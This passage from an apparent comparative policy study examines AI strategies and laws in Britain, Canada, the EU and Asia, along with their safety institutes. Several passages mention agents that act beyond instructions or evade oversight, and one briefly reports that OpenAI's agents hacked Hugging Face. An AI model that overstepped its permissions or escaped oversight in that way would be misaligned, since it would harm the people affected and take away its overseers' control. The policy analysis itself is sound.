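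These arguments work well for a biased lending model or a faulty diagnostic tool, but not for non-aligned AGI, which is a new kind of problem and has no sector regulator. The government acknowledged that some issues might "fall between the gaps" and kept open the option of rules for all sectors, but it never connected its most serious warning to its discussion of regulation.

### From a white paper to an institute

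The UK government had promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022 and published it in March 2023. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. It created no new regulator and no new legal duties. The next month the government announced the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in November.

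The warning in the 2021 strategy probably made the 2023 institute easier to set up, since some officials had already accepted the reason for it. The strategy had also raised the question of whether the government had enough technical expertise, and the institute was a way to supply it. But the institute might well exist even without the warning. Between the two, Britain changed prime minister twice, ChatGPT came out, and the government decided to host the Bletchley summit, and any of these could have mattered more.

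### Growth, security and a missing bill

In the 2024 election campaign, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim without listing a bill. Ministers first expected to publish a bill around the end of 2024. They delayed it in 2025, partly to stay close to the Trump administration, according to press reports. They later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced an AI bill.

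The government's framing changed during these delays. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 put the danger of falling behind first, although one of its 50 recommendations was to keep supporting the institute. In February the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change therefore removed some harms to ordinary people from the institute's agenda, but its research on loss of control continued.

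The basic approach to regulation stayed the same throughout. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), a written exchange in Parliament, Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was doing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood answered in September that AI brought "serious risks" and that, at home, existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". That is close to the 2018 position, although the party in power had changed and ministers were now discussing far more capable systems.

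### Loss of control returns in 2026

In September 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to restrain the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

On October 12, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, announced the domestic measures to Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He said the government had to prepare for AI agents that "act beyond their instructions". Officials would plan how to respond when agents cause serious harm, and would explore hardware that could help verify what AI developers say about their systems. The government would also use frontier AI more widely to find weaknesses in its own software. In two pilot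 programs, AI had already helped find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. The statement clearly includes both "AI creates a risk" and "AI reduces a risk".

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control and defined it as a case "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Narayan, the minister, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but the only legislation under discussion was possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The government had also left its options open in September, when Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world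 on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech given the same day, Narayan defended the emphasis on institutions by recalling that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it therefore created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors. The comparison is a good one, but it also works against him. Britain now has the reverse problem, with more than 100 technical specialists but no law that obliges a developer to let them examine a model. The problem is evident in Narayan's own statement to Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models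 before release.

The strongest language came on November 30. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes Burnham as saying the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moves toward systems that could build their successors without human control. He wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

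Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which he made public that afternoon. The institute's leaders wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that they also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. If they are right, a government that waits for such signs before it legislates may act too late.

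This is essentially the government's concern from 2021, but with a much shorter timescale. The government then called non-aligned AGI a long-term risk, near the back of a strategy about growth. Five years later, the prime minister raised a similar danger before the senior committee of the House of Commons and called for urgent international action. The institute helped bring about this change, since its staff supplied the warning. An institute can therefore influence how a government frames risk, as well as being shaped by that framing.

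### Did any legal duty follow?

Britain has passed binding rules on narrower harms. Narayan said in his speech that he had banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The best list of what is missing for frontier AI is in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published twelve days before Burnham's announcement. It identifies ten gaps, and the table compares four of them with what Burnham proposed.

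| Subject | Gap identified by the committee | Burnham's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | No statutory powers | An offer of independent evaluation by the institute |
| Safety claims | Independent verification | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
| Incidents | Mandatory reporting | Developers are "quick to report incidents" |
| Dangerous systems | A power to stop them | People can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in" |

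The subjects are similar. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote that its report had set out many of the principles that the prime minister picked up. But the committee asked for legal powers and duties, while Burnham proposed goals for an international agreement. The committee also listed liability and whistleblower protection, which are not among Burnham's four "guardrails".

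If it passes, the cyber bill would require serious attacks on essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to be reported within 24 hours. Its rules would also extend to data centers and IT providers. These duties concern cybersecurity and do not require a developer to show that a model is safe. The amendment Burnham announced is even weaker because it would only commit the government to review whether its own services should fall under the rules.

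Britain looks unlikely to pass a general AI law soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants agreement abroad before it introduces dedicated legislation at home. There is a serious argument for this order because, as Narayan pointed out, capable models spread openly across borders, so no country can protect itself alone. But an international agreement needs the support of the countries where most leading developers are based, and Trump has said he will resist restrictions. Waiting for his consent may long delay rules that Britain could apply to companies in its own market.

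The committee argued that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. Its case for new law therefore includes the risk that distrust will limit adoption, and does not present regulation as a choice between safety and growth. Canada's government builds almost its entire strategy on the same argument about trust.

### Canada's research strategy and its failed AI act

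Canada's 2017 strategy set aside C$125 million, mainly for researchers and students. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, ran the program, which centered on three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The strategy came closest to discussing risk in one of its four goals, which was for Canada to lead international thinking on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI. "Implications" may be good or bad, so a coder would give the passage none of the four codes.

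This omission does not seem serious. People knew about the risks of AI in 2017, and the US government had discussed them the year before. But a program to fund research does not have to cover regulation, and this one left room for others to study the ethics of AI. The government probably regarded AI mainly as a field of science in which Canada was strong and wanted to stay strong.

Canada's government instead gave its first detailed account of harm from AI in a bill. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, ministers introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill that also covered privacy law. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, including physical and psychological harm, economic loss and biased decisions. Companies would also have had to keep records and tell the minister about serious harm, and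 would have faced large fines for breaking the rules.

The bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so members of parliament had to consider duties without knowing who would be subject to them. Critics also objected that the government had consulted too few people before drafting the bill, that most federal bodies were exempt, and that the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry would also enforce the law. In late 2023 the minister proposed long amendments that listed types of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose AI. The amendments addressed some of the criticism but left the committee with a substantially different bill to study.

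The act's weaknesses had slowed its progress, and it was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended. The suspension ended all unfinished government bills, so the act lapsed without being voted down. Mark Carney's government did not bring it back after the election that spring, and Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI.

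By then Canada had a safety institute. The government had announced C$50 million over five years for it in the spring of 2024 and launched it that November, shortly before the international network's first meeting. Canada's part in the summits and the example of its allies probably explain the timing better than the 2017 research strategy, which had given no reason to expect such a body. Canadian researchers mattered too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and the founder of Mila, had become one of the best-known people warning about AI's dangers. The research strategy may therefore have helped the institute indirectly, by keeping people in Canada who could later study and explain the risks.

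### Trust and sovereignty in "AI for All"

Canada's strategy of June 2026, subtitled "AI for All", builds on the 2017 strategy and keeps its three institutes, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes the new task as turning strength in research into "real benefits for Canadians". The new strategy also covers risk far more extensively, as a comparison with the British strategy of 2021 shows.

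| Code | United Kingdom, 2021 | Canada, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a risk | Non-aligned AGI, deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure, bias | Deepfakes, election disinformation, biased decisions, misuse of personal data, threats from advanced AI to critical systems |
| AI reduces a risk | Fraud, illness, road accidents | Sudden decline in hospital patients, invasive species, fraud |
| Falling behind | Global competition for people, data, computing power and finance | Low use of AI by businesses, reliance on foreign computing, start-ups that leave |
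| To adoption | Confusing data protection rules, contradictory rules across sectors | Distrust, little knowledge of AI |

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls trust "the north star". The Canadian government reasons that people will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. Safety is the first of the strategy's six pillars, but the government says it matters largely because people "will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous". The strategy also states that "the risks of AI are real" and describes deepfakes as a form of sexual violence. Those passages count as "AI creates a risk" regardless of whether they also encourage adoption.

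According to Canada's AI strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The government treats this as an adoption problem and does not ask whether they might be right. It put the figure in a paragraph about Canada's "major adoption gap", next to the country's rank of 42nd out of 47 for trust in AI, and concluded that low literacy and low trust were "the binding constraints". The main remedy is free training, which may correct some mistaken fears but will not remove a danger that people have understood correctly.

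The strategy does not mention AGI or loss of control, although both were familiar subjects by 2026 and Canada had an institute to study them. It comes closest when it describes LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. The government hopes that such work will keep AI "aligned with human interests". But the strategy discusses this in a chapter on promoting Canadian companies, and it presents safety research largely as something Canada can be good at and sell.

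The government treats sovereignty as much more urgent. It warns that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw the platforms Canadians depend on, and that foreign laws may apply to sensitive Canadian data. It calls these dependencies "a strategic exposure Canada cannot afford to leave in place". It plans to build key systems at home where possible and to share or buy the rest, including through an alliance with Germany. Blakes' *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, a law firm's summary, names two main risks: trust and safety, and the lack of Canadian control over AI infrastructure. "Control" here refers to which country runs the computers, whereas Burnham used the word for whether any human can control the AI.

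The spending also favors adoption and sovereignty. The safety institute is to get C$50 million to track risks, do research and evaluate models. A fund to help smaller companies pay for computing gets C$700 million, a regional adoption program gets C$500 million, and a program for artists and other creators who use AI also gets C$50 million. Computing power costs more than evaluation, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priority, but it still suggests which problems the government most wanted to solve.

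The government promises new privacy and online safety legislation. It says this will give people legal tools against deepfakes, make conversations with chatbots safe and stop companies from misusing personal data to set prices. Aldane (2026), in *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, also identified privacy and online safety as the strategy's main concerns, but neither led the government to propose a successor to the failed act. A planned certificate for trustworthy AI products would help buyers choose but would not be required for sale.

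### What critics found missing

Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that the opposition Conservatives and independent experts found the strategy "very short on details". They were partly right about timelines. The strategy gives dates for business adoption, new jobs and a public supercomputer, but not for the planned privacy law, online safety law and certificate. This makes it harder to hold the government to its promises about protection than to those about growth.

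The complaint about jobs is stronger, because the government forecasts up to 250,000 new jobs but does not estimate how many AI might eliminate, even though one of its own charts indicates that entry-level positions are shrinking. It promises retraining and asks the national statistics agency to track the effects on work. These steps will help later, but people choosing a career now might want at least an estimated range of job losses.

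The strategy's general answer to such criticism is that AI is moving "faster than any strategy can anticipate", so the government will keep reviewing and updating the plan. This is a reasonable defense of flexible targets, but a less convincing one for leaving legislation without a date, since fast-moving technology is also a reason to set one. Torys' *AI for All* (2026) notes that the government had received more than 11,000 submissions in its consultation, so it had many suggestions about what to include.

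### Different texts, similar institutions

Britain warned about dangerous AI in its strategy 26 months before it set up its safety institute. Canada set up its own institute a year after Britain did, with no such warning in its strategy, so a warning is not necessary for a country to get an institute. The British case alone is not enough to establish whether a warning makes an institute more likely, particularly since both governments attended the same summits and joined the same network.

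The warning may have had more effect on timing and scale. Britain set up its institute first and gave it around £100 million, while Canada's initial C$50 million was worth less than £30 million. British officials who had worried about AGI since 2021 may have been readier to act. But Britain also has a larger economy, hosts Google DeepMind and wanted a leading role at the Bletchley summit, which could explain much of the difference.

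The two strategies gave a misleading impression of which government would pursue binding AI law. Canada's strategy named no dangers, but its government introduced a broad AI bill in Parliament in 2022 and spent two and a half years trying to pass it. The British government had still not introduced a bill five years after its strategy named one of the gravest dangers attributed to AI.

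## European Union: one risk-based law above many growth strategies

The members of the European Union share one AI law, the AI Act, so none of them can decide alone whether to have one, as Britain and Canada each had to. The French and German strategies are mainly about growth, but companies in both countries must follow the Act's rules on risk.

### Strategies from the capitals, a law from Brussels

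In its Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, published in December 2018, the European Commission asked every member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019. The plan had no legal force, and many governments missed the date. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) found strategies from 19 of today's 27 members in a search that ran up to early 2020. The Commission had asked governments to set out their investments and planned measures, which helps explain why they wrote a lot about investment.

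The Commission's white paper of February 2020 was instead meant to prepare a law. It proposed strict rules only for "high-risk" AI, which normally meant that both the sector, such as health care or transport, and the particular use had to be risky. A hospital's appointment system would therefore not have been covered. Developers of high-risk systems would have had duties on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

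Most of this is in the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in June 2024. The proposal replaced the two-part test with a list of uses but kept the basic idea. A reader of the white paper alone could have predicted the law quite well, but that is a weak test of framing because the Commission wrote the white paper to prepare the law.

Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations; the white paper had not mentioned them. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, jointly argued that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. National ministers vote on EU law, but the final law still included binding rules for these developers.

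### France and Germany under the four codes

| Document | Most prominent dangers | Codes | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | Inequality, dependence on American and Chinese companies | AI creates a risk, falling behind | Research money, work on ethics |
| France, 2025 | Distrust, slow use of AI by companies | To adoption | Public discussions, an evaluation institute, help for companies |
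| Germany, 2018 | Loss of prosperity and values if other countries lead | Falling behind | €3 billion by 2025, research, worker participation |
| Germany, 2026 | Lost competitiveness and sovereignty | Falling behind | Research, capacity, use in industry and health care |
| EU white paper, 2020 | Injury, discrimination, distrust | AI creates a risk, to adoption | A law on high-risk AI |
| EU AI Continent Action Plan, 2025 | Too little computing power, complicated rules | Falling behind, to adoption | Very large data centers, simpler rules |

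France had an AI strategy before the one most researchers study. According to France Stratégie, a government policy institute, ministers presented the earlier one on March 21, 2017, a day before Canada announced its own. Emmanuel Macron, elected president that spring, launched a new strategy, "AI for Humanity", in March 2018. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research gives its three parts as talent, the spread of AI through the economy and society, and ethics, with €1.5 billion of public money over the president's five-year term. A French text from this period also mentions "killer robots" and "the deepest anxieties" about misuse.

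The next phase, from 2023 to 2025, aimed to get companies to use AI. France's audit court, in a report published by Vie publique, found that the government had spent €1.1 billion on this phase and had started it without a prior evaluation. In July 2025 the government added *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), a plan to bring AI into every company.

The French texts still refer to danger. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a dossier from the government's interministerial committee on AI, cites the novelist Georges Bernanos, who feared that obedience and irresponsibility would open the way to a civilization of machines. It also uses the verb *apprivoiser*, to tame, which suggests that AI could be dangerous. But the means of taming it include public "AI cafés" and an institute that would "create trust". If trust failed, the loss would mainly be that fewer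 people used AI, so the risk is coded as "to adoption".

Three ministries, for research, economic affairs and labor, wrote Germany's first strategy, the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), after an online consultation. This was a broader group than wrote most national strategies. The strategy calls for consulting workers when employers introduce AI, probably because of the labor ministry's influence. Still, the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists competitiveness first among the strategy's goals. The strategy also clearly describes a risk that AI would reduce, since the government expected self-driving cars to make traffic safer.

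One remark by Angela Merkel, then chancellor, is harder to code. According to the German Federal Government's website, she said that prosperity depended on Germany and Europe leading in AI, as did "whether and how we can defend our European values" and protect privacy. Privacy is usually mentioned as something AI puts at risk. Merkel used it as a reason to lead in AI, presumably because the leading countries would decide how AI treats personal data. "Falling behind" is the better code, although her remark also assumes that AI can threaten privacy.

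The German Federal Government (2020) kept both aims, competitiveness and responsible AI, when it updated the strategy. Its newest AI document, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz Technologie-Roadmap* (2026), is a borderline case of a national AI strategy because it belongs to a wider technology program. The roadmap's goals include value creation, capacity, innovation and health care. In a leaflet, BMFTR's *Künstliche Intelligenz Technologie Roadmap* (2026), the research ministry describes the whole program as serving competitiveness, value creation and sovereignty.

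The Commission moved in the same direction. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 promised "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, as well as training, help with the AI Act, and better access to data. In October it published a strategy for spreading AI through industry and government. The German version, *Strategie „KI anwenden“* (2025), opens with AI's potential to transform the whole economy.

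A subject counts as an omission only if no companion document covers it, and since 2024 the AI Act has been a companion document to every strategy in the EU. A German official who leaves discrimination out of a technology roadmap can reasonably answer that a law already deals with it. If a member state's strategy leaves out risk, that is therefore weaker evidence after 2024 than before that its government has stopped worrying about AI. The exception is military AI, which the Act does not cover.

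### How 22 strategies pair fear with hope

Bucher and colleagues studied how governments use emotion in their AI strategies to get people to act. They analyzed 22 documents from 21 countries (Finland supplied two), totaling 1,068 pages and published between September 2017 and February 2020. They call these EU strategies, but two came from Norway and Iceland, which are in the European Economic Area but not the EU.

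The researchers also interviewed three people who had written or advised on strategies, and one researcher sat on three national drafting committees over six months. They took their codes from the documents, and used the interviews and committee experience to understand how officials write strategies and to check their own interpretations.

In one of the few interviews, an adviser said that the aim was "something like a political mandate for action" rather than a set of concrete measures, and complained that media "hysteria" about AI had become unbearable. Another adviser recalled that in one country the president had imposed the rhetoric, and that elsewhere the message was fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution. In terms of the four codes, some officials played down "AI creates a risk" to calm the public, while others played up "falling behind".

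Bucher and colleagues found three kinds of story in the documents. In the first, governments attach values to AI and describe good AI as serving people and treating them fairly. In the second, they present AI as familiar and as a matter of national pride. The Czech government pointed out that a Czech writer had coined the word "robot", and the Finnish government reminded readers that they already ask their phones for advice. In the third, governments express both fear and hope about AI, then tell particular people what to do.

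The third pushes readers toward implementation. The Belgian government wrote that AI "can set us free" and give people more time for family and creativity, and soon afterwards that the country was "at risk of falling behind". Bucher and colleagues compare such pairs to a battery, an idea from the sociologist James Jasper, because the contrast between a negative and a positive emotion supplies the energy to act. Fear alone might paralyze readers, and hope alone might make them complacent. Governments then call on particular groups to act. Slovak entrepreneurs must learn to use their data, Finnish designers must build in security, and teachers in Cyprus must acquire new skills.

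The category of fear includes both harms from AI, such as a recruiting tool that favored men, and a lack of AI, such as Denmark's low private investment in it. The four codes separate these. A strategy could therefore contain many fears, none of them of AI itself. The category of hope is just as mixed. The government of Cyprus hoped that AI would help prevent disasters, which would reduce a risk, while the German government looked forward to easier parking, which averts no danger.

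As a check, Bucher and colleagues had a program called VADER score every sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but nearly every strategy had some negative ones:

- Austria and Iceland had unusually large negative shares.
- Italy had fewer negative sentences, but they were sharper.
- Germany was mostly neutral and became more emotional toward the end.
- Iceland put its warnings early, while Belgium and Austria repeated theirs throughout.

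These scores deserve caution. VADER, designed for social media posts, works largely by looking up words, so it has the same weakness as a word count. Bucher and colleagues also used machine translations for Cyprus, France, Italy and Latvia. They checked these for errors that would confuse a reader, but a clear translation can still be harsher in tone than the original. That might account for some of Italy's sharpness.

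Bucher and colleagues do not claim that readers felt the emotions or acted on them. They suggest the stories are so alike because a government that repeats what others have written is harder to blame if things go badly, while an unusual story gives opponents something to attack. If so, the fears and hopes in a strategy may reflect what was safe to write in 2019 more than what ministers believed.

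### Urgency without much money

*Policy initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled government* (Van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi, 2025) gives some idea of how far governments backed their urgent language with plans. The researchers examined 26 strategies from 25 European countries and coded 816 passages about the use of AI in public administration. They sorted the plans by the four resources a government can draw on: information, legal authority, money, and its own staff and organization.

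Governments had many plans to improve data and work with private companies, but few to fund AI in their own offices or build their staff's skills. This is odd, because they had agreed to make the public sector a "trailblazer". It may also make them more dependent on suppliers, because an office without specialists will find it hard to judge the products it is offered.

Van Noordt and colleagues chose to study obstacles to using AI and left its consequences to other researchers. Their framework therefore lists ethical concerns among the barriers, alongside poor data and a shortage of experts. Someone coding the same passages for risk would need to check the original wording, because a plan for an ethics board might be meant to protect citizens or to reassure hesitant civil servants.

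### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and harmful manipulation. High-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or decides on loans, are legal but come with duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. At the third level, people must be told that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most AI falls into the fourth level, which has no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules because nobody can know all their uses in advance. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. The Act presumes that the most capable models are those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations,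 a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers of these models must also test for "systemic" risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Commission justifies the Act with several frames. It writes that most AI systems pose little or no risk and can help solve social problems, that certain systems create risks, and that the Act lets Europeans trust AI. The first point helps explain the Act's risk levels. If most AI is harmless or useful, a law that treated every system alike would impose burdens that outweighed its protections.

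### Delays and first enforcement

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules (Euronews, 2025). After negotiations, Parliament and the member states adopted the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

| Rules | Original date | Date after the change |
|---|---|---|
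| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers had until December 2, 2026 to mark the output of older generators |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
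| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance harder than expected. They also said they were not lowering the level of protection. That may be true in the long run, but someone rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 will have less protection than the original law would have given. The amendment also weakened the staff training duty. Companies once had to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

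This is one of the better cases for the idea that framing predicts policy. The Commission began to write about complicated rules in April 2025 and proposed a delay seven months later, and the delay was law by the following summer. But the standards were late, so even a Commission with no interest in growth might have had to postpone the rules. Deregulation alone also doesn't explain the new ban.

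Critics disagree about what was wrong with the amendment. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gained time without fixing this. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers worry more about weak enforcement. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

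*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, how these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that incidents like the hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents were likely to happen again. The duties of 2024 made these questions about loss of control possible, though none of the growth documents of 2025 would have led a reader to expect them.

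### Why 27 countries are not 27 confirmations

Counting each EU member state separately distorts a test of whether governments that warn about AI go on to regulate it. Suppose a researcher studies all 27 EU countries and 40 others, and records whether each country's strategy warns clearly about harm from AI.

| Invented data | Strategies with warnings | Of these, countries with a binding AI law | Strategies without warnings | Of these, countries with a binding AI law |
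|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 20 | 5 (25%) | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Inside the EU | 20 | 20 (100%) | 7 | 7 (100%) |
| All countries | 40 | 25 (63%) | 27 | 12 (44%) |

Both inside and outside the EU, countries whose strategies contain warnings are as likely to have a law as countries whose strategies don't. They seem much more likely to have one in the combined data only because the EU's single law is counted 27 times, once for each member state, and warnings happen to be common in member states' strategies.

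The strategies aren't independent either. Governments wrote many of them in response to the same Coordinated Plan, and they borrowed each other's stories. Austria's strategy is full of warnings, Germany's is mostly neutral, and member states fall into all four of Antoine and Chalmers's clusters, but the same law applies to all of them. A sound comparison counts the EU once and sets the AI Act beside the white paper. Norway and Iceland need the same care because EU legislators marked the Act as relevant to the whole European Economic Area.

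### What remains national

Member states can still be compared on what they decide for themselves, such as spending, enforcement and safety institutes. In February 2026 the German cabinet adopted a bill to enforce the Act. According to the industry association KI Bundesverband's summary, *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), the federal network regulator would be the central authority, with the financial regulator responsible for AI in finance and 16 state authorities for areas such as education. Under the bill, a company that asked to test a system in real conditions could go ahead if it heard nothing for 30 days. The president of Bitkom, another industry association, said in its *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) that the bill would decide whether the Act became a project for innovation or for bureaucracy.

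Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, introduced the bill to enforce the EU's AI Act in parliament with a story about a founder from Munich. In *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, Wildberger (2026) said her first customer was American because the rules there were quicker and simpler to apply. He thus presented the Act as a danger before he mentioned any of the dangers of AI it is meant to address. Germany cannot repeal the Act, but a government that thinks this way may well enforce it lightly.

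France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on January 31, 2025, days before it hosted the Paris summit. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) notes that INESIA brings together existing bodies. Its four members are the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a government office that analyzes digital platforms, and the national testing laboratory, LNE, which had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems (LNE, 2025). The government's dossier called INESIA a first in Europe, although the British institute was more than a year older.

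The AI Act did not oblige France to create INESIA, so the institute is better evidence of how France frames AI risk than the law is. Descriptions of the institute match how the French government wrote about AI in 2025. LNE describes public trust as fundamental to the widespread adoption of AI, and InDiplomacy quotes the AI minister, Clara Chappaz, as saying that the institute would let everyone "use AI in confidence". But a secretariat for defense and national security leads INESIA, which suggests that the government was also concerned about attackers and foreign states. The government probably timed the institute's creation to the summit.

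## Japan, South Korea and India: growth strategies followed by safety institutes

Japan, South Korea and India all began with AI strategies about growth or social benefits, then announced safety institutes between early 2024 and early 2025. South Korea now has a general AI law that allows fines, Japan has an AI law without fines, and India has no AI law.

### The first strategies under the four codes

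Japan drew up an AI technology strategy and a roadmap for industry in March 2017. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019) is much broader and easier to compare with other countries' strategies. South Korea published its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in December 2019. In India, the finance minister asked NITI Aayog, a government policy institute, to set up a national AI program. The institute's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2018 as a discussion paper, deliberately left out costs and details of execution.

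| Code | Japan, 2019 | South Korea, 2019 | India, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reduces a risk | "Reducing the number of accidents caused by human factors to zero" | Crime, poor care for older people | AI can "augment the scarce personnel and lab facilities" in health care |
| AI creates a risk | Too much convenience "could amplify the negative ramifications of AI" | Deepfakes, cyberattacks, job losses | AI may "impinge on one's privacy" |
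| Falling behind | "an increasingly fierce battle for supremacy" | Weaker technology than the leading countries | "AI research in India is still in its infancy" |
| To adoption | Without safety technology, "it will be difficult for AI to be widely accepted" | Rules that keep new products off the market | "High resource cost and low awareness" |

The Japanese strategy presents falling behind as the main danger. In the introduction, the government wrote that American and Chinese companies had pulled ahead. It calculated that Japan's labor productivity would have to grow by more than 6 percent a year for a decade to catch up with that of the United States, Germany and France. Ethics takes up one of about 70 pages. There the government warned about an "excessive pursuit" of convenience without naming a particular harm, although the research plans elsewhere in the strategy include work on removing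 bias and explaining AI decisions.

Of the strategies in this group, India's most clearly presents AI as a remedy. NITI Aayog began with shortages in health care. India had 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommended one. It had more than a million new cancer cases a year but barely 2,000 pathologists experienced in cancer. Patients from four northern and eastern states traveled more than 1,800 kilometers on average to a leading cancer hospital in Mumbai. NITI Aayog proposed software to help general pathologists make good diagnoses, so that fewer patients would depend on scarce specialists.

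Using AI to diagnose cancer earlier counts as "AI reduces a risk", because late diagnosis is a danger. So does using it to prevent food scarcity, which NITI Aayog expected wasteful farming to make worse. But higher incomes for farmers and better access to schooling are benefits that fit none of the four codes. A coder who counted every shortage as a danger would make India's government look much more concerned with safety than it was.

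NITI Aayog also wrote several pages on ethics, privacy and security, covering biased data, data collected without proper consent, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Even there, it presented AI partly as a remedy, arguing that algorithms might be less biased than the people who now make decisions. The technical introduction defined superintelligence but did not discuss any danger from it.

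In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) welcomed India's strategy but found that it fell short on privacy, ethics, fairness and accountability. NITI Aayog had covered most of these subjects, so the weakness was mainly in its remedies. It wanted a data protection law, but for harm caused by AI software it preferred a negligence test to strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product causes even if it was careful. It also wanted "safe harbours" to protect companies that had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor their products, and a bar on lawsuits based only on fear of future damage.

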